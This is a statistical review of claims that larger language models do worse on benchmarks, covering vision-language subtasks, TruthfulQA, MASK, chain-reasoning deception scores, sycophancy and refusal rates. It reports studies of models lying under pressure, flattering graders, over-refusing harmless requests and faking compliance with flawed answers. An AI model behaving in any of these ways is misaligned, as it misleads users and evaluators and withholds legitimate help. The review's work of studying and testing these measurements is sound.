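| Total | 375 | 133 | 54 | 16 |

A lead of five answers can be strong or weak evidence. In one flagged case, the smaller model correctly answered five questions that the larger model got wrong, and the reverse never happened, which gives a p of 0.03. In another, the corresponding counts were 54 and 49, which gives a p of about 0.35.

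The 133 uncorrected results are hard to interpret because the study selected cases that favoured the smaller model. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, the smaller one will lead by at least five questions, and so be selected, about 16 per cent of the time by chance. About 23 per cent of these selected pairs will have a p-value below 0.05, compared with at most 5 per cent in an unselected test. *On the Limits of Scale* acknowledges the problem and calls these p-values exploratory.

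The Benjamini–Hochberg correction aims to keep the expected share of false findings at 5 per cent or less. It sorts m p-values and accepts the r smallest, where r is the largest number for which the r-th p-value is at most 0.05 × r/m. Correcting for the 375 cases sets the threshold at about 0.007 and leaves 54 of them. But those 375 had already passed the filter, so it is fairer to correct for all 10,434 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00008 and leaves 16. Even then, the 5 per cent limit is approximate, because the tests share models. If an 8B model's score is too high by chance, inverse scaling is more likely to appear when it is compared with a 32B model and less likely when it is compared with a 4B one.

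The 16 discoveries also overlap. Applying the correction to the published counts shows that they involve only ten combinations of a subtask and a larger model. Four of the 16 compare the same InternVL model, 30B-A3B, with four smaller ones on detecting fake photographs. In a rerun of one of these comparisons, the smaller model scored 23.5 per cent on questions with four options, about what guessing would give, and the larger one scored 2.3 per cent. A score that far below chance suggests a cause other than weak perception, possibly unusable answers. The study's error analysis left out responses that were empty or a single non-letter character.

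Rerunning the same models on different hardware, with the same questions and settings, changed the smaller model's lead by up to 11 answers in the six cases checked. In 259 of the 375 cases, the lead is 10 answers or fewer.

Trends in the other direction were far more common. In 5,000 comparisons, the larger model led by at least five answers, and 2,478 of these remain significant under the same correction for 10,434 tests. When the study compared only the smallest and largest models of each family, the smaller one led by five or more answers in 9 of 666 comparisons. Accuracy was not monotone in size in 87 per cent of the 171 combinations of family and subtask with at least one flagged case. The study is good evidence that particular larger models do worse on particular subtasks, but it shows little inverse scaling in the strict sense.

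### The same problem in the brevity study

Hakim also selects and tests on the same data. The paper picks the 115 problems on which small models did better, then compares small and large models on those same problems. It reports p-values below 0.001 for every dataset and a significant negative correlation between size and accuracy, but the selection guarantees a difference in that direction. If 19 small and 4 large models each had an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, the average gap on problems where the small models led by more than five points would be about 26 points, close to the reported 28.4.

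Those model counts come from the paper's list, which contains 19 models with up to 10 billion parameters and only four with 70 billion or more. The paper's text instead mentions 10 small and 11 large models. All four of the largest models on the list are Llama models, so the comparison confounds size with model family.

The experiment that gives the paper its title has a related weakness. A prompt for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on the selected problems from 40.2 to 66.5 per cent. But these were problems on which large models had done unusually badly with one prompt, so the models would probably do better with almost any other. A prompt that allowed no explanation also raised their accuracy, to 61.7 per cent. Brevity may still help, and the size of its effect could be measured by running the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems, or by selecting problems with one group of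 models and testing them on another.

### Total parameters, active parameters or compute

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, so the number of *active* parameters is smaller than the total. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. It ranks above the 8B model by total parameters but below the 4B model by active parameters.

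*On the Limits of Scale* orders models by total parameters. Of its 375 cases, 326 remain if the larger model must be at least double the smaller one's size by total parameters, and 239 remain if it must be at least double by active parameters. The 2,220 comparisons removed by the active-parameter rule have a case rate of 6.1 per cent, against 2.9 per cent for the rest. Much of the apparent inverse scaling therefore comes from models that are larger on only one of the two measures.

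The choice can also change a test's result. Multi-view Reasoning, which tests whether models can tell which way a camera is moving, is the only subtask with flagged cases in all four families. The published leads are enough to rank the models' scores within each family. By total parameters, the larger model does worse in 28 of the 47 pairs, better in 17 and equally well in 2, and the permutation test over whole models gives a one-sided p of about 0.15. By active parameters, the larger model does worse in 31 pairs and better in 14, and p is about 0.05. Both values are too low, because this subtask was singled out from many for standing out. A McNemar test on the questions gives a p of about 0.000005 for a single pair, Qwen 8B against 32B, but this real difference between two models is weak evidence about the effect of size.

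Ranking models by training compute can produce yet another order. Among the models in the Inverse Scaling Prize, DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has 70 billion. Yet Wei and colleagues list slightly more training compute for Chinchilla, 563 zettaFLOPs against 546 (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations). Researchers should therefore choose a measure of "scale" before they see the scores, and name it in their claims.

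### When no single order is right

A researcher who doesn't want to choose between two measures can use a *partial order*. One model then counts as larger than another only if it is at least as large on both measures and larger on at least one. Some pairs have no order, and the hypothesis makes no prediction about them.

Isotonic regression still works. It minimises the same weighted squared error, but only the pairs with an order have to satisfy an inequality. Merging neighbours is no longer enough, because a model can have several neighbours. Call a set of models an *upper set* if it includes every model larger than any of its members, and a *lower set* if it includes every smaller one. The non-decreasing fit is then

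gᵢ = max over upper sets U containing i of ( min over lower sets L containing i of the average score in both U and L ).

The table applies this to the six Qwen3-VL models on 150 jigsaw puzzles, with scores worked out from the published leads.

| Qwen3-VL model | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 32 | 22 |
| Correct answers | 97 | 126 | 107 | 90 | 93 | 106 |
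| Fit, ordered by total parameters | 97 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 106 |
| Fit, partial order | 93.5 | 108 | 108 | 93.5 | 108 | 108 |

Ordering by total parameters requires 30B-A3B to do at least as well as the 4B and 8B models. The partial order drops this requirement and places 30B-A3B level with the 2B model. The study's strongest case of a smaller model beating a larger one, the 4B model's lead of 36 correct answers over 30B-A3B, therefore no longer counts as one. The second strongest case still counts, because the 32B model is larger than the 4B model on both measures and has 33 fewer correct answers.

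The likelihood-ratio tests also work for partial orders, but the weights of the chi-bar-square distribution depend on which inequalities are assumed. The weights given earlier for four models apply only to a complete order, so a test under a partial order usually needs simulation.

### What else changes with size

Parameters and compute give the same order for the PaLM models, but the amount of training text also differs. Wei and colleagues added a 1B model that Google had trained on 40 billion tokens, while the three larger models were trained on 780 billion. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so it rises about 156-fold from 1B to 8B and only eight- or ninefold at each later step. A trend across all four models is therefore a trend in both size and amount of training text.

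Leaving out the 1B model changes several labels in the PaLM table. Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction then rise at every step. Memo Trap still falls between 8B and 62B, but only by 2.5 points (z = 1.2). Of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues call U-shaped, only NeQA and Sig Figs keep a clear fall and rise among the models trained on the same amount of text. The falls in the other four may still be effects of size, but comparisons with the 1B model can't establish this because it was trained on a different amount of text.

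Other model families have their own confounds. In 104 of the 375 vision-language cases, the two models have different types of image encoder, the component that turns a picture into input for the language model. In the InternVL3.5 cases among these, the larger model's encoder is about twenty times as big as the smaller model's.

Training every size on the same amount of text doesn't isolate size either, because larger models then get less text per parameter. PaLM's 8B model was trained on about 98 tokens per parameter, and its 540B model on 1.4. If a developer instead keeps that ratio fixed, larger models are trained on more text. To separate the effect of size from the effect of the amount of text, a developer would have to train several sizes on several amounts. Researchers could then test for a trend across sizes at each amount, treating the amounts as blocks.

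## Does honesty fall with model size?

A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. A model that repeats a popular myth it has learned as fact is honest but untruthful, while one that has learned the myth is false and repeats it to help sell something is dishonest. Knowledge increases with model size, so a benchmark that doesn't separate honesty from truthfulness can show honesty rising when only knowledge has risen. The best-known evidence that larger models do worse is about truthfulness, while most of the newer evidence is about honesty.

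### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model trained to imitate human text may get better at imitating human errors as it grows. The researchers judged full-sentence answers from four model families. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They recorded separately whether each answer was informative.

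| Family and sizes | True (%) | Trend z | True and informative (%) | Trend z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 175B | 37.0, 31.9, 23.6, 20.4 | −8.2 | 14.2, 19.3, 19.3, 18.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-Neo/J: 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6B | 43.6, 37.9, 40.0, 26.8 | −6.4 | 10.3, 16.2, 21.9, 18.2 | +5.1 |
| GPT-2: 117M, 1.5B | 35.4, 29.3 | −2.6 | 12.4, 20.8 | +4.6 |
| UnifiedQA: 60M, 220M, 770M, 2.8B | 58.0, 56.9, 49.7, 54.0 | −2.5 | 8.0, 8.6, 12.2, 19.1 | +7.3 |

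The z values come from the Cochran–Armitage test with equally spaced sizes, and they treat all answers as independent.

Truthfulness falls overall with size in every family. GPT-3's score falls at each step, but the last step is too small for the all-steps test to confirm an unbroken decline (p = 0.06). GPT-Neo/J and UnifiedQA each rise once, but the order test does not reject an unbroken decline for either (p = 0.63 and 0.22). UnifiedQA's rise at the end is weak evidence of a U-shaped trend (p = 0.08 in the turn test). When each model is treated as one observation, the larger model is less truthful in 17 of the 19 within-family pairs, and the permutation test gives a two-sided p of 0.005.

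In the other half of the table, the share of answers that are both true and informative rises with size in every family, and the same permutation test gives a p of 0.03. This share can rise while the share of true answers falls because small models often avoid falsehood by giving answers with no content. True but uninformative answers make up 22.8 per cent of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers and 2.2 per cent of the largest's.

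Neither the smallest nor the largest GPT-3 model dominates the other when answers receive graded marks. Suppose a false answer scores 0, a true and informative one scores 1, and a true but uninformative one scores w, between 0 and 1. The smallest model then averages 0.142 + 0.228w and the largest 0.182 + 0.022w, so the largest does better if w is below about 0.19 and worse if it is above. The claim that larger models are less truthful therefore depends on how much credit a true but uninformative answer, such as "no comment", deserves.

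The choice of questions also worked against the largest GPT-3 model (175B). The researchers tested candidate questions on that model, discarded those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. On the 380 questions written without this filter, its average truth score was 0.284, above the 6.7B model's 0.258 but well below the smallest model's 0.378. The decline from smallest to largest therefore does not depend on the filter, though the decline from 6.7B to 175B may. Prompts mattered more than size. The 175B model's share of true answers ranged from 12.5 to 58.1 per cent, depending on the instructions.

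### What later models did

An appendix to *TruthfulQA* reports that the downward trend reversed in later models. On the multiple-choice version, models from Anthropic, DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT improved again at their largest sizes. Each family had only three sizes, so this is a weak test of a turn from falling to rising scores. The Anthropic model also still got worse with size unless Anthropic trained it to behave as if prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the improvement may come more from training than from size.

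*The MASK Benchmark* states that still larger models have since reversed the trend, and cites *Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting better capabilities as evidence of safer behaviour. A truthfulness score can be misused in this way because it rises when a model knows more facts, even if the model is no less willing to say things it believes are false. More generally, a safety benchmark whose scores rise with general capability may measure little besides capability.

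TruthfulQA is also dated as a test. *Truth Neurons* (2025) cites a finding that a simple decision tree can score 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, and uses a newer two-choice version instead. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that small models often scored nearly as well as large ones on a small, easier subset. The original decline is best read as a result about models from around 2020, most of which had not been trained in how to answer people.

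### Is there a transition near 3.5 billion parameters?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, tries to say where the decline stops. The preprint covers 63 base models (models without later training as assistants) from 16 families. It compares their scores on TruthfulQA with those on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, which it uses as its measure of reasoning. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family, it computes

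coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score.

In most model families, the coupling is negative at small sizes and positive at large ones. The often-quoted figure of 3.5 billion parameters is the estimated size at which it changes from negative to positive in one family, Pythia. In other families the change occurs anywhere from 0.12 billion parameters (OPT) to 7 billion (Falcon), and in the Phi and Qwen3 models the coupling is never negative.

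The sign of the coupling depends only on whether each of the two scores rose or fell, so monotone rescaling doesn't change it. But as long as HellaSwag rises with size, the sign only shows whether TruthfulQA rises or falls. A switch from negative to positive coupling then means that TruthfulQA is U-shaped in size, which a turn test on the counts for each family would test directly.

Most of the other claims depend on the scale used for the scores. The size of the coupling is a ratio of two score differences, so rescaling either score changes it. Rescaling also affects the straight-line growth of the coupling with the logarithm of model size, the differential equation fitted to the scores and the "dimensional collapse" found by principal component analysis. It cannot move the crossing point past a tested model, but the exact position between two models depends on the scale because it comes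 from a fitted curve.

The correlation of −0.989 in Pythia is less informative than it looks, because any two scores correlate strongly and negatively if one rises steadily with size and the other falls steadily. Amin describes it once as the correlation below the transition and once as the correlation across all eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. If it covers all eight, TruthfulQA is very unlikely to have recovered by the largest size. The 95 per cent interval for the crossing point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, past the largest Pythia model, so the curve may never turn within the tested range.

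One analysis divides each model's scores by its network's width, and the correlation then becomes positive in all five families examined. Every model gets a different divisor, so this is not a monotone rescaling. Suppose HellaSwag rises from 30 to 60 and TruthfulQA falls from 25 to 20 while the width grows from 1 to 10 units. After division, HellaSwag falls from 30 to 6 and TruthfulQA from 25 to 2, so the correlation is positive. Amin acknowledges that a shared, growing divisor can produce this result on its own, and offers a separate experiment on the output layer as support.

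The preprint also lists three predictions as confirmed, but these are its own analyses of other laboratories' models rather than independent replications. The first is that OLMo has a coupling of exactly zero, because its TruthfulQA score is 31.1 per cent at both 1 and 7 billion parameters. However, Amin used OLMo's scores to calibrate the formula for the boundary. With 817 questions, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is also about 4.5 points, so the coupling could be anywhere from −0.32 to +0.32, a range wider than the preprint's boundary zone of −0.1 to +0.1. The second prediction is about how well the fitted equation predicts Llama 2, and the third is that Qwen3 has positive coupling at every size.

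The Qwen3 result could equally be evidence against a universal transition. Amin attributes it to better training data but acknowledges that other parts of the recipe changed too. Despite the title, none of this concerns lying, because a base model that picks a false answer on TruthfulQA may have learned the falsehood.

### MASK: comparing statements with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* was built to separate honesty from knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, and the test has three steps:

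1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two further questions check that the answers are consistent. If they are, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares them.

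An example is a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief. Otherwise, the statement is honest or evasive, or the model has no consistent belief. Accuracy measures whether the belief matches the facts.

Accuracy on MASK rises with training compute (Spearman correlation +0.87). Honesty's correlation with compute is −0.60, so among the 27 models, those trained with more compute tend to lie more often. This does not establish that lying rises at every step or within any one family, or that compute is the cause.

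If the 27 models were independent draws, a correlation of −0.60 would have a p-value of about 0.001. But they come from only five groups, GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek, and models from one developer share data and training methods. Differences in data and training methods matter even between models of the same size. Among three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 lies in 26.7 per cent of cases, Llama 3.1 in 43.5 per cent and Llama 3.3 in 44.9 per cent.

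### Does an evasive answer count as honest?

The honesty score in these correlations is 100 per cent minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and missing beliefs count as honest. Readers can try other scoring rules on the published results for each model. Qwen2.5 is the most useful family because it has seven sizes.

| Qwen2.5 (per cent) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B | Trend z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
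| Evasive or no belief | 68.7 | 47.4 | 35.5 | 32.1 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 | |
| Honesty, if these count as honest | 84.6 | 73.1 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 50.8 | −23 |
| Honesty, if they count as dishonest | 15.9 | 25.7 | 30.7 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 23.2 | +4.0 |
| Honesty, if they are left out | 50.8 | 48.9 | 47.6 | 42.6 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 32.0 | −9.7 |
| Accuracy | 20.8 | 28.8 | 46.8 | 51.6 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 66.0 | |

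Under the benchmark's own rule, honesty falls at every step except from 14B to 32B. The larger model is less honest in 20 of the 21 pairs, which gives a two-sided p of 0.003 when each model is treated as one observation. It is less clear whether the rise at 32B is real, because the order test gives a p of 0.42 with its usual mixture and 0.04 with the adaptive method of Al Mohamad and colleagues.

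If only explicit honesty counts, honesty rises with model size up to 3B and then falls. The turn test confirms both the rise and the fall (p = 0.007 after correction for five possible turning points), but the trend test still gives a significant rise. If evasive answers are left out, honesty again falls with model size.

The same comparison is also possible in the Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 families. The larger model is less honest in 30 of all 34 within-family pairs under the benchmark's rule, in 29 if evasive answers are left out, and in only 14 if they count as dishonest. The permutation test over whole models gives two-sided p-values of 0.0006, 0.002 and about 0.5 for these three counts, respectively. So the larger models in these families take a position more often and lie more often, but they do not make fewer honest statements.

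The result comes from a narrow set of models. All five families are from Alibaba or Meta, and Qwen2.5 supplies 21 of the 34 pairs. Without Qwen2.5, the first p-value rises to 0.15. Honesty also doesn't fall steadily in every family. Llama 3.1's lying rate is 23.5 per cent at 8B, 43.5 per cent at 70B and 28.0 per cent at 405B, so its honesty is U-shaped. Qwen1.5's honesty also recovers at its largest size, and both curves easily pass the turn test on individual answers.

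Small models also have fewer opportunities to lie, because they more often lack a belief, and a model without a belief cannot lie by this definition. The seven Qwen2.5 models rank in the same order by accuracy and by rate of lying. *The MASK Benchmark* therefore repeats its analysis without the cases in which a model had no belief. The correlation between compute and honesty is then weaker but still negative. A stricter measure counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. With the no-belief cases excluded, this measure shows no correlation with compute.

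The smallest Qwen2.5 model should not be called honest. When it takes a position, that position matches its belief about half the time, as expected by chance on yes-or-no propositions. Ten attempts raise its rate of lying from 15.4 to 41.1 per cent, compared with a rise from 49.2 to 61.9 per cent for the 72B model.

The automated pipeline is another source of doubt. It agreed with human labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 checked cases, but that is only about five cases per model, too few to tell whether its errors vary with model size. They might, for instance, if small models write answers that are harder to interpret.

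*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ran MASK again and concluded that scale tends to improve accuracy in open models but "does not consistently raise honesty". This claim is weaker than inverse scaling because it rules out only a steady rise. Larger open models scored higher on MASK in *DeepSight*, which fits the weaker claim better than it fits inverse scaling.

### Deception without pressure

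*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* found the opposite tendency with a task that gives the model no reason to lie. The prompt lists who can contact whom among invented people, and the model must say whether the first person can reach the last through the others. The chain is complete in one version and missing a link in the other, where the right answer is no. The model then answers a second question about a shorter stretch of the broken chain that contains the same gap.

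The *deceptive behaviour score* is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The *deceptive intention score* is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's accuracy on complete chains to its accuracy on broken ones, so it measures a lean towards yes or no. The study also includes a reversed form of every question and combines the results to cancel a preference for either word.

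These scores fall with parameter count, with R² values of 0.34 and 0.36. Only eight of the sixteen models have published sizes, and they come from six developers. If the eight were independent, the p-values would be about 0.13 and 0.12. Qwen3 is the only family that appears at more than one size (30 and 235 billion parameters). This is weak evidence of any trend, and almost none of it comes from comparing models within a family.

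The scores also depend on ability. A model that solves every chain scores zero on both. One that answers by coin toss scores zero on intention but 0.25 on behaviour, because it has a one-in-four chance of being wrong first and right second. A model that can follow short chains but not long ones can score far higher. On chains of ten people, GPT-4.1 mini scores 0.62 and GPT-4.1 scores 0.27. The behaviour score could therefore rise and then fall as models become more capable, even if their honesty stayed the same. The study states that neither score can establish deception by itself, and it relies on the two being high together. But a model that loses track of long chains and assumes they are complete would also score high on both.

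The study's combined score can also hide differences between models. It is the geometric mean of the scores on the two forms of a question, so it is zero whenever either score is zero. On chains of ten, o3-mini scores 0.000 on the original questions and 0.104 on the reversed ones, while o4-mini scores 0.000 and 0.001, so both have a combined score of 0.000.

### Why the two studies disagree

The size measure is probably not the main reason MASK and the chain study disagree. MASK orders its models by compute and the chain study by parameters, but on MASK lying also rises with parameter count within Qwen2.5. The choice of models doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B and a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters. On MASK, lying rises with size across these three models, from 23.5 to 43.9 to 53.5 per cent of cases.

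Differences between the tasks explain the two trends better. On MASK, a more capable model has more beliefs to contradict and is better at playing its assigned role. On the chain questions, it makes fewer of the errors that count as deception. Both trends could appear even if a model's willingness to say what it believes is false did not depend on size.

Other measures of dishonesty do not necessarily agree with MASK either. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models pretend to comply with a harmful request while giving a deliberately flawed answer. Across nine models, this rate had a Spearman correlation of −0.31 with the rate of lying on MASK (p = 0.42). With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 or stronger to be significant, so the two measures may still be related, but one cannot be used in place of the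 other.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) measured a special form of it in six small vision-language models. Each model scored up to 173,810 generated portraits on how well they matched their written descriptions, and explained its scores. A judgement counted as sycophantic if the score was at least 70 out of 100 but the explanation mentioned less than 30 per cent of the described features (weighted by how distinctive they were) and did not merely copy the description.

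| Model | Parameters | Sycophantic judgements (%) | Average score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 450M | 22.3 | 88.8 |
| Gemma-3 | 4B | 11.1 | 86.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2B | 12.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7B | 10.5 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7B | 6.0 | 73.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 8B | 8.5 | 56.0 |

Shah and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the sycophancy rate and the logarithm of model size (p = 0.002). Much of this correlation comes from the smallest model, and without it the correlation is −0.71 (p ≈ 0.18). A rank test on all six models, which uses only their order, gives a two-sided p of 0.08.

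With so many judgements, the rises from Gemma-3 to Phi-3.5-Vision and from LLaVA-1.6 to MiniCPM-V-4.5 are far beyond sampling error, so the decline across these six models is not unbroken. Each model comes from a different developer, so none can be compared with another from the same family. The measure also favours harsh graders, since a model that seldom gives 70 points has few chances to be sycophantic. When Shah and colleagues instead used the average gap between score and cited evidence, the correlation with size was −0.74 (p = 0.09).

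## Does refusal change in one direction with model size?

Models should refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones, so a claim about refusal and model size needs a separate refusal rate for each kind of request.

### Two order hypotheses

Let hᵢ be the probability that model *i* refuses a harmful request and bᵢ the probability that it refuses a harmless one, with the models numbered from smallest to largest. Positive scaling means opposite things for the two rates:

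- Harmful requests: h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ … ≤ hₖ, with at least one strict inequality.
- Harmless requests: b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ bₖ, with at least one strict inequality.

If both rates rise with size, larger models are more cautious, and if both fall, they are more permissive. Only a rise in h together with a fall in b means that larger models are better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The p-value for that joint claim is the larger of the p-values for the two rates, as in any intersection–union test.

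Some studies combine the rates into one number instead. In 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues published *RefusalBench*, which is unrelated to the 2025 benchmark of the same name. It puts 141 protein-design questions to 19 models, five times each. The questions come in sets of three (benign, borderline and dual-use) that differ mainly in how dangerous the protein's source is. Each model's score, Youden's J, is its refusal rate on dual-use questions minus its refusal rate on benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refuses 94.6 per cent of all questions but has a J of only 0.04, because it refuses benign questions almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 refuses 46.3 per cent and has the highest J, 0.79.

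J weights the two refusal rates equally, which can decide how models rank. Grok 4.20 refuses 81.7 per cent of dual-use questions and 3.0 per cent of benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 refuses 100 per cent and 32.9 per cent. Grok has the higher J, but Opus would rank higher if answering a dual-use question were more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one. Refusal may not always be right for the dual-use questions, since they keep a legitimate research context.

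A model can also avoid giving harmful help without refusing, so its refusal rate can differ from how often it does no harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put 50 harmful requests to GPT-6-Luna three times each. A keyword detector found explicit refusals in 46.0 per cent of the responses, while only 2.7 per cent successfully gave harmful help and about half did neither.

### Are the two failures related?

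*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and *harmful compliance* is the share of toxic prompts that it answers unsafely. On OR-Bench, which combines prompts that sound riskier than they are with a smaller set of toxic prompts, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032 (p = 0.89). The paper concludes that a model's over-refusal carries essentially no information about its harmful compliance.

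That conclusion is too strong, because the near-zero correlation depends on one model. Airavata, an Indian model, refuses 40.7 per cent of the harmless prompts, while no other model refuses more than 11.2 per cent. It also complies with 11.7 per cent of the toxic prompts. Without Airavata, the correlation is −0.40 (p ≈ 0.08). Spearman's coefficient for all 21 models is −0.31 (p ≈ 0.17). These values weakly suggest a trade-off, with models that refuse more harmless prompts complying with fewer toxic ones. With 21 models, only a correlation beyond about 0.43 in either direction would be significant, so the data can't establish that the two failures are independent.

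Measurement error may also have weakened the correlation. The audit had two language models judge the responses. The over-refusal rates they assigned to the tested models correlated at 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

The audit's practical point that neither failure rate can stand in for the other still holds, because Qwen2.5-7B has low rates of both failures (0.80 and 0.16 per cent) and Airavata has high rates of both.

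Differences between developers can hide a trade-off within each developer's models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and 270 harmless versions of them. The rank correlation between violations and over-refusal was only −0.10 across all models, but it was strongly negative within the Claude and Gemini families.

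### Graded refusals and the choice of cut-off

Many responses are neither a clear refusal nor a full answer. *RefusalBench* sorts responses into full compliance (52.8 per cent), partial compliance (15.8 per cent), indirect refusal, which deflects the request or answers a different one (1.1 per cent), and direct refusal (29.1 per cent). The remaining 1.3 per cent were off-topic, cut short or empty.

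The refusal rate depends on where one draws the line. The strict definition, direct plus indirect refusals, gives 30.2 per cent. The lenient one gives 47.3 per cent because it counts everything except full compliance, including the off-topic and empty responses. (The paper's methods section defines the strict rate differently, as direct refusals plus non-responsive answers, which would give 30.4.)

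Across all questions, the two definitions rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.997, but they reverse the order of some models on the dual-use questions. The table counts off-topic and empty responses as non-refusals.

| Dual-use questions (per cent) | Direct refusal only | Direct or indirect refusal | Anything from partial compliance upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27.2 | 42.1 | 63.4 |
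| MiniMax M2.7 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.4 | 17.0 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.2 |

Gemini ranks third, second or first of the four models, depending on the cut-off, because it seldom refuses outright but fully answers only 16.2 per cent of the questions. If the four models were successive sizes of one family, the shape of the scaling curve would also depend on the cut-off.

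The remedy is to test the order at every cut-off, because a model that refuses more at all of them stochastically dominates the other. The p-value for the claim that refusal rises with size is the largest p-value across the cut-offs. The claim is rejected if the order test rejects a rise at any one cut-off, after correction for the number of cut-offs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are a small example, assuming Pro is the larger model. Each gave 235 responses to the dual-use questions.

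| Cut-off | Flash Lite | Pro | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal only | 7 | 15 | 0.04 |
| Direct or indirect refusal | 7 | 40 | below 0.000001 |
| Anything from partial compliance upwards | 16 | 191 | below 0.000001 |

Pro refuses more at every cut-off, with a p-value of 0.04 for the whole claim. But the 235 responses come from asking each of 47 questions five times. If a model always gave the same kind of response to the same question, the effective sample would be 47 and the p-value about 0.22. Testing only the strict definition would have missed this weakness. Pro also refuses more of the benign questions (3.8 against 0.0 per cent), so the difference between the two models looks more like rising caution than better discrimination.

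Sometimes the choice of cut-off does not change which model declines more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorted responses to 100,000 mostly ordinary prompts into refusals, pivots, requests for clarification and answers. Beam declined less often than GPT-OSS-120B at every cut-off. The rates were 2.3 and 4.3 per cent for refusals alone, 3.4 and 4.8 per cent with pivots included, and 5.3 and 6.4 per cent with requests for clarification included as well.

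Testing every cut-off still assumes that the grades are in the right order. For harmful requests, this means partial compliance must be less harmful than full compliance. But a detailed answer with warnings could be more dangerous than a short one without them, and then no cut-off would help.

### A test within one family

The audit of 21 models includes three sizes of Qwen2.5. It gives percentages and confidence intervals but not counts, so the counts below are approximate. The widths of the intervals imply about 80,000 harmless and 655 toxic prompts for OR-Bench, and about 122,500 harmless prompts for ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups.

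| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | 640 (0.80%) | 136 (0.17%) | 256 (0.32%) |
| Harmless ToxiGen prompts refused | 4,070 (3.32%) | 3,160 (2.58%) | 4,200 (3.43%) |
| Toxic OR-Bench prompts with an unsafe answer | 1 (0.16%) | 0 | 0 |

For harmless prompts, positive scaling would be a fall in refusals. Treating the prompts as independent, the tests give these results:

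| Test | OR-Bench | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in refusals, z | −14.7 | +1.6 |
| Order test of an unbroken decline, p | below 0.00000001 | below 0.00000001 |
| Turn test, z of the fall to 32B | 18 | 10.8 |
| Turn test, z of the rise from 32B | 6.1 | 12.3 |

The turn test shows that over-refusal falls from 7B to 32B and rises from 32B to 72B on both OR-Bench and ToxiGen. The trend test shows a large fall on OR-Bench but no significant trend on ToxiGen, because the rise cancels the earlier fall only on ToxiGen. The trend results alone could therefore suggest that the effect of size depends on the benchmark, even though the shape is the same on both. The desired behaviour, answering harmless prompts, rises and then falls with size, which is inverted-U scaling.

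Dependence between prompts is unlikely to explain the turn. Even the weakest of the four changes, the rise on OR-Bench, would remain significant at the 5 per cent level unless its variance were about 14 times as large. Judging errors are a more serious threat, because that rise is only 0.15 percentage points. The audit's two judges differed by 0.10 points on Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal on ToxiGen, and an error of that size affecting one Qwen model more than another could produce much of the OR-Bench rise. Judging errors would less easily explain the 0.85-point rise on ToxiGen.

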